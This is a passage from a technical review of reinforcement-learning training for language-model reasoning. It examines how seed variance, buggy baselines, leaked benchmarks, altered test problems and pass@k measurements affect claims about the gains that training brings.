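| Liang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | average of 12 tests | 1.7 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B and 7B models | 3 each | avg@32 on six mathematics tests | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* | Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | pass@1 | 0.8 |
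| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3 | pass@1 on AIME | 0.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | 3 per reward | pass@1 on LiveCodeBench | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32B | 3 per reward | pass@1 on LiveCodeBench | 0.5 or less |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, supervised | 3 | 1,000 Greek questions | 4.4 |

Most of the reinforcement-learning figures are between 0.4 and 1 point, but three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The usual 95% interval extends from about half to six times the estimate, so the true value behind a reported 0.5 could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 3. The scores are also calculated differently, with some averaged over many tests or sampled answers, and every figure still includes some noise from testing.

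The 32-billion-parameter programming runs may have varied so little because the model was large. Their stability could also come from starting with a model that had already learned to reason from worked solutions, using a very small learning rate (the size of each update), or training for thousands of steps. Some results were still less stable than the overall score. With the strictest reward, the share of hard problems that failed because of a wrong answer or a crash had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Each run took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, which helps explain why experiments with twelve seeds are rare.

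The Greek result is the outlier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed only the seed and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They describe the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error. They seem to be comparing the full range of 7.7 points with a margin of error of 3.4 points, but a range and a margin of error measure different things. If 3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs is about 2.5 times as large.

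These runs are a weak guide to RLVR because they used supervised training, in which the model imitates given solutions instead of sampling its own rollouts. Most of the spread also comes from one run, in which the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The researchers nevertheless withdrew five conclusions after the experiment, because all the single-run effects of data and recipe they had been interpreting were smaller than 7.7 points.

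*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used three runs of one recipe to estimate the highest reachable score, with a margin of error of about 2 points. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) notes that its intervals account only for the choice of problems. After adding the variance between two training seeds, it estimates that the smallest detectable effect is about 3 points.

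### Two claims that need different numbers of runs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for the number of runs each method needs if a study is to have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% level:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across runs, so detecting a two-point difference between variants takes about four runs of each. Detecting a one-point difference takes 14 runs of each, and half a point takes 54. The spread is larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where detecting a one-point difference takes more than 60 runs of each variant.

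The gain from RLVR itself is much easier to establish. At 7.76 points, it is about ten times the standard deviation between runs, so even a single run would have shown it. Chance in training can't explain gains of that size with correct rewards. Liang and colleagues can't attribute all of the gain to correct answers, though, because they trained no model on random rewards and did not measure how much of it came from answer format.

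A comparison between correct and random rewards is less certain than a comparison with the base model. Shao and colleagues found a 7.7-point gap between correct and random rewards on MATH-500. More of the uncertainty in that gap comes from the random-reward run, because such runs vary far more than ordinary ones.

Whether a variant of an algorithm appears to beat the original can depend on the seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* compares GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. On AIME, Cue-GRPO's pass@1 was 0.1 points below GRPO's with one seed, 1.0 above with another and 0.5 below with a third. The paper's main experiment used the seed with the 1.0-point lead. Cue-GRPO's lead at pass@256 was more stable, ranging from 2.3 to 4.4 points across the three seeds.

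### Variants that won repeatedly

Some variants beat GRPO in every repeated run. *The Illusion of Diversity* introduces VEPO and compares it with GRPO on three matched seeds. VEPO led in avg@32 by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points with the larger one. Differences this consistent are very unlikely to come from the training seed. The result still depends on how well the GRPO baseline suited the task, which repeated runs can't show.

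*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) tests a method that predicts which problems the model will sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong, then trains mostly on those. Koyluoglu compared it with uniform sampling of problems on Qwen3-1.7B in ten batch configurations, which differ in the number of problems per step and rollouts per problem. He took unusual care over the uniform-sampling baseline, using the best learning rate for each method in each configuration and two seeds per setting, for 168 runs in all.

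The new method won in seven of the ten configurations, with an average lead of 0.64 points. Koyluoglu calculates that this lead is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between runs of the same setting. That calculation seems to account only for variation between seeds. The lead also varied between configurations, from −1.4 to +2.1 points. If we treat the ten as a sample of possible configurations, the average lead is 1.9 standard errors from zero.

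The lead also depended on the learning rate. It was 0.26 points when both methods used a common rate and 1.31 points when both used twice that rate. In the smallest configuration, doubling the learning rate lowered uniform sampling's score from 40.95% to 36.89%. A paper that tried only the higher rate could have reported a four-point improvement over uniform sampling, when uniform sampling only needed a lower learning rate.

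Koyluoglu's result is compatible with that of Liang and colleagues. Several of their intervals would include a true advantage of 0.64 points. They also used one batch configuration and one recipe, which may not have suited every method.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) reports a larger lead. Across five seeds per method, CompPO's best accuracy averaged 61.7% and GRPO's 56.2%, and every CompPO run beat every GRPO run. The lead was similar at three learning rates. But the GRPO baseline learned from only 16 responses per update, and a check with 64 was a single run. These results show that CompPO is better in this small-batch setting, but they don't establish that it would beat GRPO with a more usual batch size.

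### A baseline weakened by software bugs

Extra seeds can't correct an error that affects every run of the baseline. The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, followed by RLVR. Several papers reported better results from newer "mixed-policy" methods, which combine imitation and reinforcement learning in one stage. Limozin, Durech and colleagues found two such baseline errors behind these reported gains (*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

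The larger error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits a batch into micro-batches, adds up the parameter changes computed from each, and makes one update from the total. When users moved part of this work from the GPU to the CPU, a bug introduced in September 2024 made the update include only the first micro-batch, so the model learned from a fraction of its data. The software gave no error message.

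The other error was in OpenRLHF, a program for training language models. It averaged the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) within each mini-batch and then averaged the results, although the mini-batches contained different numbers of tokens. For example, if one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the average loss per token is 1.1. Averaging the two averages gives 1.5 instead, because the shorter mini-batch gets as much weight as the longer one.

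Limozin and colleagues fixed the errors separately and together, with three seeds each time, and measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT on six tests:

| Version of the SFT baseline | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors present | 48.3% | 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1% | 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4% | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0% | 0.2 |
| Independent software (verl) | 53.8% | 0.1 |

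The faulty baseline was quite stable across seeds, but it was 5.7 points too low. The corrected score agrees with results from independently written software, which is much better evidence that it is right than stability across seeds. The larger error was in DeepSpeed, which verl doesn't use, and the mixed-policy methods ran on verl, so that error weakened only the baseline.

With both stages done correctly, the standard approach averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2% for SRFT, the best mixed-policy method. SRFT's own baseline had a different flaw, an SFT learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers. In the replication, better settings raised that baseline from 48.3% to 53.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard approach scored 43.7%, while the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5%.

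The corrected comparison also has weaknesses. Limozin and colleagues took most of the mixed-policy scores from the original papers, and those on Llama often came from a simpler chat template. They retrained two of the methods, with one seed each, and their LUFFY run averaged 46.3% on the mathematics tests, below the 50.1% in the original paper. SRFT still had the highest average on three tests outside mathematics, at 62.5% against 59.9%. For two of the five methods, Limozin and colleagues could not fully verify how the original baseline had been trained. The corrected scores undermine the published claim that mixed-policy methods are better, but a mixed stage might still help after a proper SFT stage.

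The bugs were in supervised training, so they don't cast doubt on GRPO's gains over a base model. The same experiments provide some support for those gains. Over three independent runs of both stages, adding RLVR after correct SFT raised the mathematics average from 52.2% to 57.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 33.9% to 43.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, with standard deviations below one point.

### Which training problems are hard?

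Many selection methods rely on the share of a problem's rollouts that are correct, but a handful of rollouts can't measure that share well. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail all eight rollouts about one time in six. The problem then looks impossible, although the model could learn from it.

An earlier study labeled some hard problems unlearnable because models occasionally solve them but hardly learn from them. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) examined this claim by training Qwen2.5-0.5B with five seeds on 1,023 MATH problems. The model did improve on the problems labeled unlearnable, at about a third of the rate for the learnable ones.

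The set of unlearnable problems was much less stable than this difference in speed. Each seed produced a set of 145 to 150 problems. The original rule for combining seeds excludes a problem if it earned no reward in at least one run, which left 74 problems over five runs. Excluding only problems that earned no reward in any of the five runs left 228. In a further check, the model solved 116 of 218 problems that the original rule had removed for lack of reward at least once in 128 later attempts, so a problem that earns no reward during training isn't necessarily impossible for the model.

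To find out how much of the disagreement came from training, Chakma and colleagues tested one model twice, with 32 rollouts per problem each time. They measured agreement as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Agreement was 0.80 between the two tests of the same model and 0.75 between models trained with different seeds. Retesting one model therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement that had seemed to come from training. In their model of this effect, agreement is 0.63 with eight rollouts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.90 would take about 242 rollouts, an extrapolation beyond the 128 they measured.

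A training method can work even if its labels of problem difficulty are unreliable. Chakma and colleagues trained models after removing hard problems using one of two similar rules. One rule discarded 5% of the usable training signal and the other 28%. With five seeds for each rule, the final scores differed by less than one point, too little for the experiment to distinguish from zero. Unreliable labels are therefore a bigger problem for claims about which problems a model can learn than for methods that require only a rough estimate of difficulty.

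## Do the gains hold on other models and new problems?

A gain can appear in repeated training runs and still be limited to one model or one kind of problem. Most of the results so far come from Qwen models on mathematics tests, some of which had probably leaked. To see how widely the gains hold, researchers have trained other models on other tasks, re-scored published models on a newer exam, and altered the test problems.

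### When the model can already do some of the task

Random rewards raised Qwen's mathematics scores but not those of most other models. *Mirage or Method?*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, proposes that the model's family matters less than how well it could already do the task. The researchers call this model-task alignment and measure it with pass@k. If a model gets *c* of *n* sampled answers to a problem right, they estimate

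$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and average over the problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong. A model with 2 correct answers out of 16 has a pass@1 of 12.5% but a pass@8 of 77%. A high pass@k therefore means that the model can find the answer, even if it usually doesn't.

They tested both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three mathematics tests and four collections of logic puzzles. By their measure, the match between model and task was strong for Qwen on mathematics, and for both models on two parts of the KOR-Bench puzzle collection. These were Operation, which defines new arithmetic symbols, and Counterfactual, which has questions about invented premises. The match was weak for Llama on mathematics and for both models on the other puzzles, including SynLogic, a set of 35 puzzle types. Neither model completed any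 truncated KOR-Bench puzzle word for word, so there was no sign that those puzzles had leaked into the training data.

The table gives scores from *Mirage or Method?* in percent. Test-time RL trains on the test questions with majority answers as labels, and the other methods use separate training problems.

| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 (strong) | Qwen, Operation (strong) | Qwen, SynLogic (weak) | Llama, MATH-500 (weak) | Llama, Operation (strong) | Llama, SynLogic (weak) |
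|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Incorrect labels | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| One selected example | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 | 69.2 | 0.8 |
| Test-time RL | 62.1 | 55.6 | 1.8 | 41.2 | 83.6 | 0.8 |

Correct rewards raised the score in all 22 combinations of model and test. For the most part, the other methods worked only where the match was strong.

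Training only on wrong answers, which lowers the probability of wrong rollouts and ignores correct ones, followed a similar pattern. It took Qwen to 68.7% on MATH-500, close to the 71.0% from ordinary training, but left its SynLogic score at 1.5%. Training only on correct answers raised the SynLogic score to 24.8%. This makes sense because a model that is nearly always wrong learns little from having its wrong answers penalized.

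There are exceptions in both directions. Llama's match with mathematics was supposedly weak, yet training on wrong answers alone raised its MATH-500 score to 36.9%, achieving most of the gain from ordinary training, and test-time RL improved it more than correct rewards did. On Counterfactual, where the match was strong, incorrect labels lowered Qwen's score from 17.2% to 12.8%. Llama already scored 86.4% there before training, so it had little room to improve. The researchers give no cut-off between a strong and a weak match, so the measure is a useful guide but can't yet be tested as a rule.

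Some of the baselines are also doubtful. Qwen's 40.8% on MATH-500 is close to what Wu and colleagues measured with the chat template that lowers this model's score. On Operation, Qwen scored 42 points higher after training on the selected logic puzzle than before, even though it had nothing to learn from. The puzzle was so hard that Qwen never earned a reward, so every advantage was zero, and its entropy and response length hardly changed. A difference in how the trained and untrained models were tested could explain the gap, and it would also inflate the Operation gains from random and incorrect rewards.

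This weakens the paper's case against Wu and colleagues, who attribute Qwen's gains from random rewards to leaked tests. The Llama results on Operation are still evidence against leakage as the only cause. Llama improved under every spurious reward, and code reasoning can't explain those gains because it wrote no code on Operation before or after training with these rewards. But each gain is measured from the same baseline score. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests the test has 250 questions. On a test of that size, two equally good models could differ by about 8 points, nearly as much as the 8.8-point gain from random rewards.

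The paper's best evidence is for ordinary RLVR on puzzles the models couldn't do. Qwen rose from 8.0% to 46.4% on KOR-Bench's Logic category after training on SynLogic puzzles, while random, incorrect and format rewards all left it below 7%. Since the format reward didn't help, learning where to put the answer doesn't explain the gain. Each figure comes from one training run, but a difference of about 40 points is far outside the usual spread between runs.

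### Published models under one protocol

Most claims about RLVR come from papers with different set-ups. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-scored many of the released models with the same program. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost relative to its starting model.

| Model | Starting model | Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | +12.6 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
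| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | +12.2 | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | +15.1 | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | RL | +13.3 | +10.7 | +4.3 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | RL | +19.3 | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | RL | +0.2 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | RL | +1.7 | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | RL | +3.0 | +7.6 | +4.7 |
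| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | RL | +2.9 | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | supervised | +3.7 | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | supervised | +7.6 | +8.0 | +10.7 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | supervised | +11.2 | +18.2 | +18.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found statistically significant gains for models that started from a Qwen base model, most consistently on the large tests MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained between 13 and 18 points on Minerva Math, which shows little sign of leakage.

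The results were much weaker for R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The Open-RS models showed no significant improvement in the re-scoring, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

The size of a reported gain can depend heavily on the base model's score. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues measured a 15.4-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, but in the re-scoring the gain was only 2.0 points, from 20.7% to 22.7%. The base model scored 12 points higher in the re-scoring, while the trained model's score barely changed.

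Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the smaller gains on AIME 2025 as overfitting. With ten runs per model on each exam, sampling alone rarely produces a difference of more than about 4 points, so LIMR and Oat-Zero did improve on the 2024 problems, but they showed no comparable gain on the 2025 ones. FastCuRL is a poor example of this pattern because its gains on the two exams differ by 2.9 points, about one standard error.

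Overfitting during reinforcement learning is only one possible cause of the smaller gain on the 2025 exam. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of some 2024 problems before this training, so its pretraining data may be the cause. The 2025 exam was also harder for the model, which scored 8.7% on it before training, compared with 20.7% on the 2024 exam. A model may need a larger improvement before it solves any more of the harder problems. The difference may also come from which 30 problems each exam happened to include.

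The supervised models kept their gains on AIME 2025, and Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised training generalises better. But these models were trained to imitate long solutions from stronger models, and they could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, while the models based on Qwen2.5-Math were limited to 4,096. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing a model to download than for judging whether imitation is a better method than reinforcement learning. Open Reasoner Zero gained almost equally on the two exams, which is evidence that gains from reinforcement learning on a base model can carry over to the newer exam.

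### The same practice for every model

A trained model may score higher partly because it has practised the kind of task on the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, therefore gave every model the same practice before testing it, first with one-example training and then with test-time RL.

In the originally reported scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After the practice, this lead almost vanished. For a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining, the practice reduced reinforcement learning's gain on MATH-500 from 49.4 points to 5.8. The base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the version already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek's distilled models kept an advantage over the Qwen base models, an advantage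 Wang and Heckel attribute to learning from a stronger teacher.

The experiment shows that a short run with one known answer can recover most of the gains from several longer published runs. It can't show that reinforcement learning does nothing, because the short run is itself reinforcement learning. The gains may also have shrunk partly because the set-up changed, since the earlier scores came from other papers and Wang and Heckel limited answers to 3,072 tokens. The different set-up may be why the trained Llama model lost almost four points after extra training.

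Training on the test questions could also let a model memorise its own majority answers. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. The scores nearly matched, so memorising those answers does not explain the gains. The check does not rule out an effect from problems that leaked before this training began, because those could be in either half.

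### Training on the test set itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, compared ordinary RLVR with an "oracle", a model that trains on the test problems and their correct answers. They define the oracle performance gap as

$$\text{gap}=\frac{S(\text{trained on test set})-S(\text{trained on training set})}{S(\text{trained on test set})}$$

where both scores *S* are on the test set. One would expect the oracle to win easily. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it hardly won at all:

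| Test | Before training | RL on 10% of training set | RL on full training set | RL on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% |

The gap was also small with another algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, and on question sets about medicine and logic. (A fourth main test, HeadQA, has baselines identical to the scores after supervised training on its test set. One of the two is probably a copying error, so its apparent gain of 23 points is unreliable.)

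Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that holding back test problems no longer measures generalisation, but their results also fit a more optimistic reading. If training on the test problems is no better than training on other problems of the same kind, the gain didn't come from memorising the training problems. GRPO is also a slow way to memorise, because the model learns only whether each answer is right and never sees the solution. On MATH and DeepScaleR, training on a tenth of the data worked almost as well as training on all of it, which suggests that the model was learning something general about the task, such as a better way to use what it already knew.

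The experiment can't detect leakage in pretraining, because both models start from the same base. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the gains over the untrained model rule it out, but training could also make a model better at recalling leaked problems. Their contrast with supervised training is weak because the large gap between using the training set and using the test set comes from a method that made the model worse. The untrained model scored 68.8%, but after supervised training on worked MATH solutions it scored 42.0% with the training set and 64.2% with the test set.

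They also trained on 2,000 similar problems and tested on other problems, sorted into five groups by how much their text resembled the training set. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on the most similar group, 6.5, 5.0 and 1.3 points on the next three, and lost 2.5 points on the least similar. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same steady decline. Each group had 80 problems, so a 2.5-point loss is only two problems. The decline is therefore more credible than the claim that training hurts performance on dissimilar problems.

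### New numbers in old problems

Changing the numbers in a problem should show whether a model has memorised the answer. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turned AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems into templates. In one problem, two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. The template changes the speeds but keeps their sum at 30. At 20 and 10 miles per hour, the cyclists meet 30 miles from the faster rider's starting point instead of 27.

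Yao and colleagues made up to five versions of each problem and calculated two scores. The loose score is the average accuracy over the versions. The strict score counts a problem only if the model solves every version. They report that models with 7 billion parameters lost on average 47.9% of their AMC score, 58.8% of their AIME 2024 score and 72.9% of their AIME 2025 score. They attribute these losses to reinforcement learning that exploits superficial patterns.

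Those averages compare the original score with the strict score, which would be lower even without memorisation. A model with an 80% chance of solving each version would score 80% on the originals but 0.8⁵ = 33% on the strict measure. Light-R1-7B-DS scored 40.8% on AIME 2024 and 40.6% on the altered versions by the loose measure, so the new numbers made almost no difference to its accuracy. Its strict score was 23.8%, which counts as a 42% loss.

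The averages also include the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose AMC score fell further than any trained model's, from 36.9% to 2.0%. Without it, the average AMC loss is 38.5%.

A fairer test compares the gain over the base model before and after the numbers in the problems change. The next table gives this gain in points, calculated from the original and loose scores.

| Model | AMC 2023, original | AMC 2023, altered | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, altered | AIME 2025, original | AIME 2025, altered |
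|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 7B | +24.5 | +29.5 | +13.0 | +12.5 | +7.7 | +8.3 |
| Oat-Zero, 7B | +28.7 | +31.7 | +23.2 | +14.4 | +4.4 | +5.2 |
| DAPO, 32B | +58.9 | +58.3 | +42.9 | +43.0 | +33.8 | +29.4 |
| SRPO, 32B | +53.3 | +46.5 | +46.8 | +39.0 | +23.0 | +22.4 |

Most of the gain remains with the new numbers, and for the 7-billion-parameter models on AMC it grows, because the base model's score fell more than the trained models' scores. This is nearly the opposite of the paper's headline. Memorised answers would be wrong for the new numbers, so they can't explain most of these gains. The main exception is Oat-Zero on AIME 2024, where more than a third of the gain disappears. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that this model's gain on that exam didn't carry over to the next one, so part of it is probably specific to those problems.

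A good deal of the gains could still come from models learning to format their answers correctly, which would carry over to altered problems just as well as better reasoning would. Yao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 36.9% on AMC 2023, almost 20 points lower than Hochlehnert and colleagues did.

A lower score on altered problems is also hard to interpret by itself, because the new versions may be harder. Contest authors pick numbers that make a solution work out neatly, and other numbers can require longer arithmetic or create extra cases. DAPO's model lost 0.8 points on the altered AIME 2024 problems and 5.1 on the altered AIME 2025 ones. Memorisation in pretraining would cause a larger drop on the 2024 problems, because the 2025 exam is newer than the Qwen2.5 base model, so greater difficulty or chance is a better explanation for this pattern. Memorisation is more likely to have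 contributed to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's loss of 14 points on AMC by the loose measure, since the model could complete many of the original problems from their opening words. Both memorisation and added difficulty can lower a score at once. Comparing a trained model with its base removes the effect of added difficulty only if that effect is about equal for both.

### New rules

Changing a problem's rules is a harder test than changing its numbers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite MATH problems so that each stated a false rule, such as a different order of arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if it followed that rule. Their RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on a standard set of MATH problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

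The paper calls the fall on the rewritten problems definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. In one example, the model ignored the new rule and used the usual order of operations. But an unfamiliar rule makes a problem harder even for someone who reasons correctly, because every step requires suppressing a habit. Some of the rewritten problems were also faulty. Three doctoral students checked 50 of them and judged about 95% solvable, so faults probably explain only a small part of the fall.

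The drop from 74.8% to 41.2% is between two tests of the same trained model, so it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Training would have helped with new rules if the untrained model had scored 35% on the rewritten problems, but would have done harm if it had scored 45%.

RLVR can improve counterfactual reasoning when models are trained on it. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) trained models to work out what would have happened if something in a program had been different. The gains carried over to counterfactual questions in ordinary language, and larger models gained more. Gains from supervised training on the same kind of task did not carry over. This is evidence against a general inability to reason from new premises, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics teaches that skill.

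### New contests

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, argue that altering problems doesn't remove contamination entirely, because a model that has memorised the reasoning for the original problem can reuse it on the altered one. They test models on contests soon after the problems appear, with four answers per problem, and flag results for any model released after the contest. They find that many models scored 10 to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than expected, which they take as a sign of contamination.

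Their leaderboard can show that a model solves problems it hasn't seen, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed, because it leaves out models without reasoning training. Measuring that contribution requires testing the base model on the new contest too, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did with AIME 2025. Even then, a new exam may contain old material. Balunovic and colleagues found eight of the AIME 2025 problems online in similar form.

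## Does a real gain mean a new ability?

Training can make a model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, or it can let the model solve problems it could not solve before. Both raise pass@1. To tell them apart, researchers give the base and trained models many attempts at each problem and compare the share of problems each solves at least once (pass@k at large k).

### Estimating pass@k

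Sampling exactly k answers to each problem and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Researchers usually sample more answers and apply the formula that *Mirage or Method?* uses, which averages the result over every possible set of k answers. Each set has the same distribution as k fresh samples, so the estimate is right on average, whatever the model's true success rate. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, for c correct answers out of n, is too low on average. For example, if a model has an even chance of solving a problem, its true pass@2 is 75%. With two samples, the simpler formula gives 0%, 75% or 100% for zero, one or two correct answers, and averages 62.5%. The usual formula gives 0% if neither answer is right and 100% otherwise, which averages 75%.

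Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Take a test with two problems:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98.1% |
| After training | 90% | 0.5% | 45.3% | 63.7% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it has almost stopped solving B. It can still solve B, with a probability above 99% of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts.

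### Base models catch up at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in many published models. On six mathematics tests, it compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the versions that Zeng and colleagues had trained from them. It also covered Oat-Zero and DAPO, which have strong AIME scores, and models for programming and for problems with images. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without solved examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

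The trained models were ahead with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
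|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%, while pass@1 on them rose from 9.9% to 42.5%.

These figures are more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes base models as ahead at large k everywhere. After the shorter training, the models trained with each of the six algorithms it compares scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and those trained with three of the algorithms (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) also did so on the Omni-MATH test problems. The differences are around a point or less, so it is safest to treat them as ties. The clear loss on Omni-MATH came with longer training.

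Large k also removes most of the format gain. The base model's 34.5% on MATH-500 is far below the 64.6% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, and Yue and colleagues say that base models often formatted answers badly when prompted without examples. A model that formats one answer in three correctly loses many points at k = 1 but almost none at k = 256. Part of the apparent gain in sampling efficiency is therefore better formatting.

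On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model. As evidence, they show that the base model assigns low perplexity to the trained model's responses, which means that it gives their tokens high probability on average. This evidence covers only two AIME problems, and because perplexity is an average, it can be low even if the base model would rarely make a few decisive choices. Suppose the base model gives 20 tokens in a 6,000-token response a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, while the trained model gives each a probability close to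 1. Those 20 tokens raise the base model's perplexity by only about 2%, but they make it less likely to produce the whole response by a factor of 10⁶⁰.

They found a different pattern for distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well above the base model at every k they tested. The teacher's solutions give the model information that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't.

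### Could the base models be guessing?

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is nonsense. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries. Guessing helps a model more if its answers vary more. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that a base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts at an AIME problem, compared with 8.0 for its trained version.

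Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that looked guessable. The base model then had sound solutions to five of six hard problems (they left out an ambiguous seventh), and the trained model to four of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the unit tests.

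The programming results are the best answer to the objection. The AIME check covers too few problems to show how much guessing raises the scores, so I would give little weight to either model's AIME score at k = 1,024.

### What repeated failure can prove

A model that fails a problem 64 times in a row may still have a success rate as high as 4.6%, the upper end of a 95% interval. That limit falls to 1.2% after 256 failures and 0.3% after 1,024, but it never reaches zero. Language models give some probability to every token, so in a literal sense every solution is within the base model's range.

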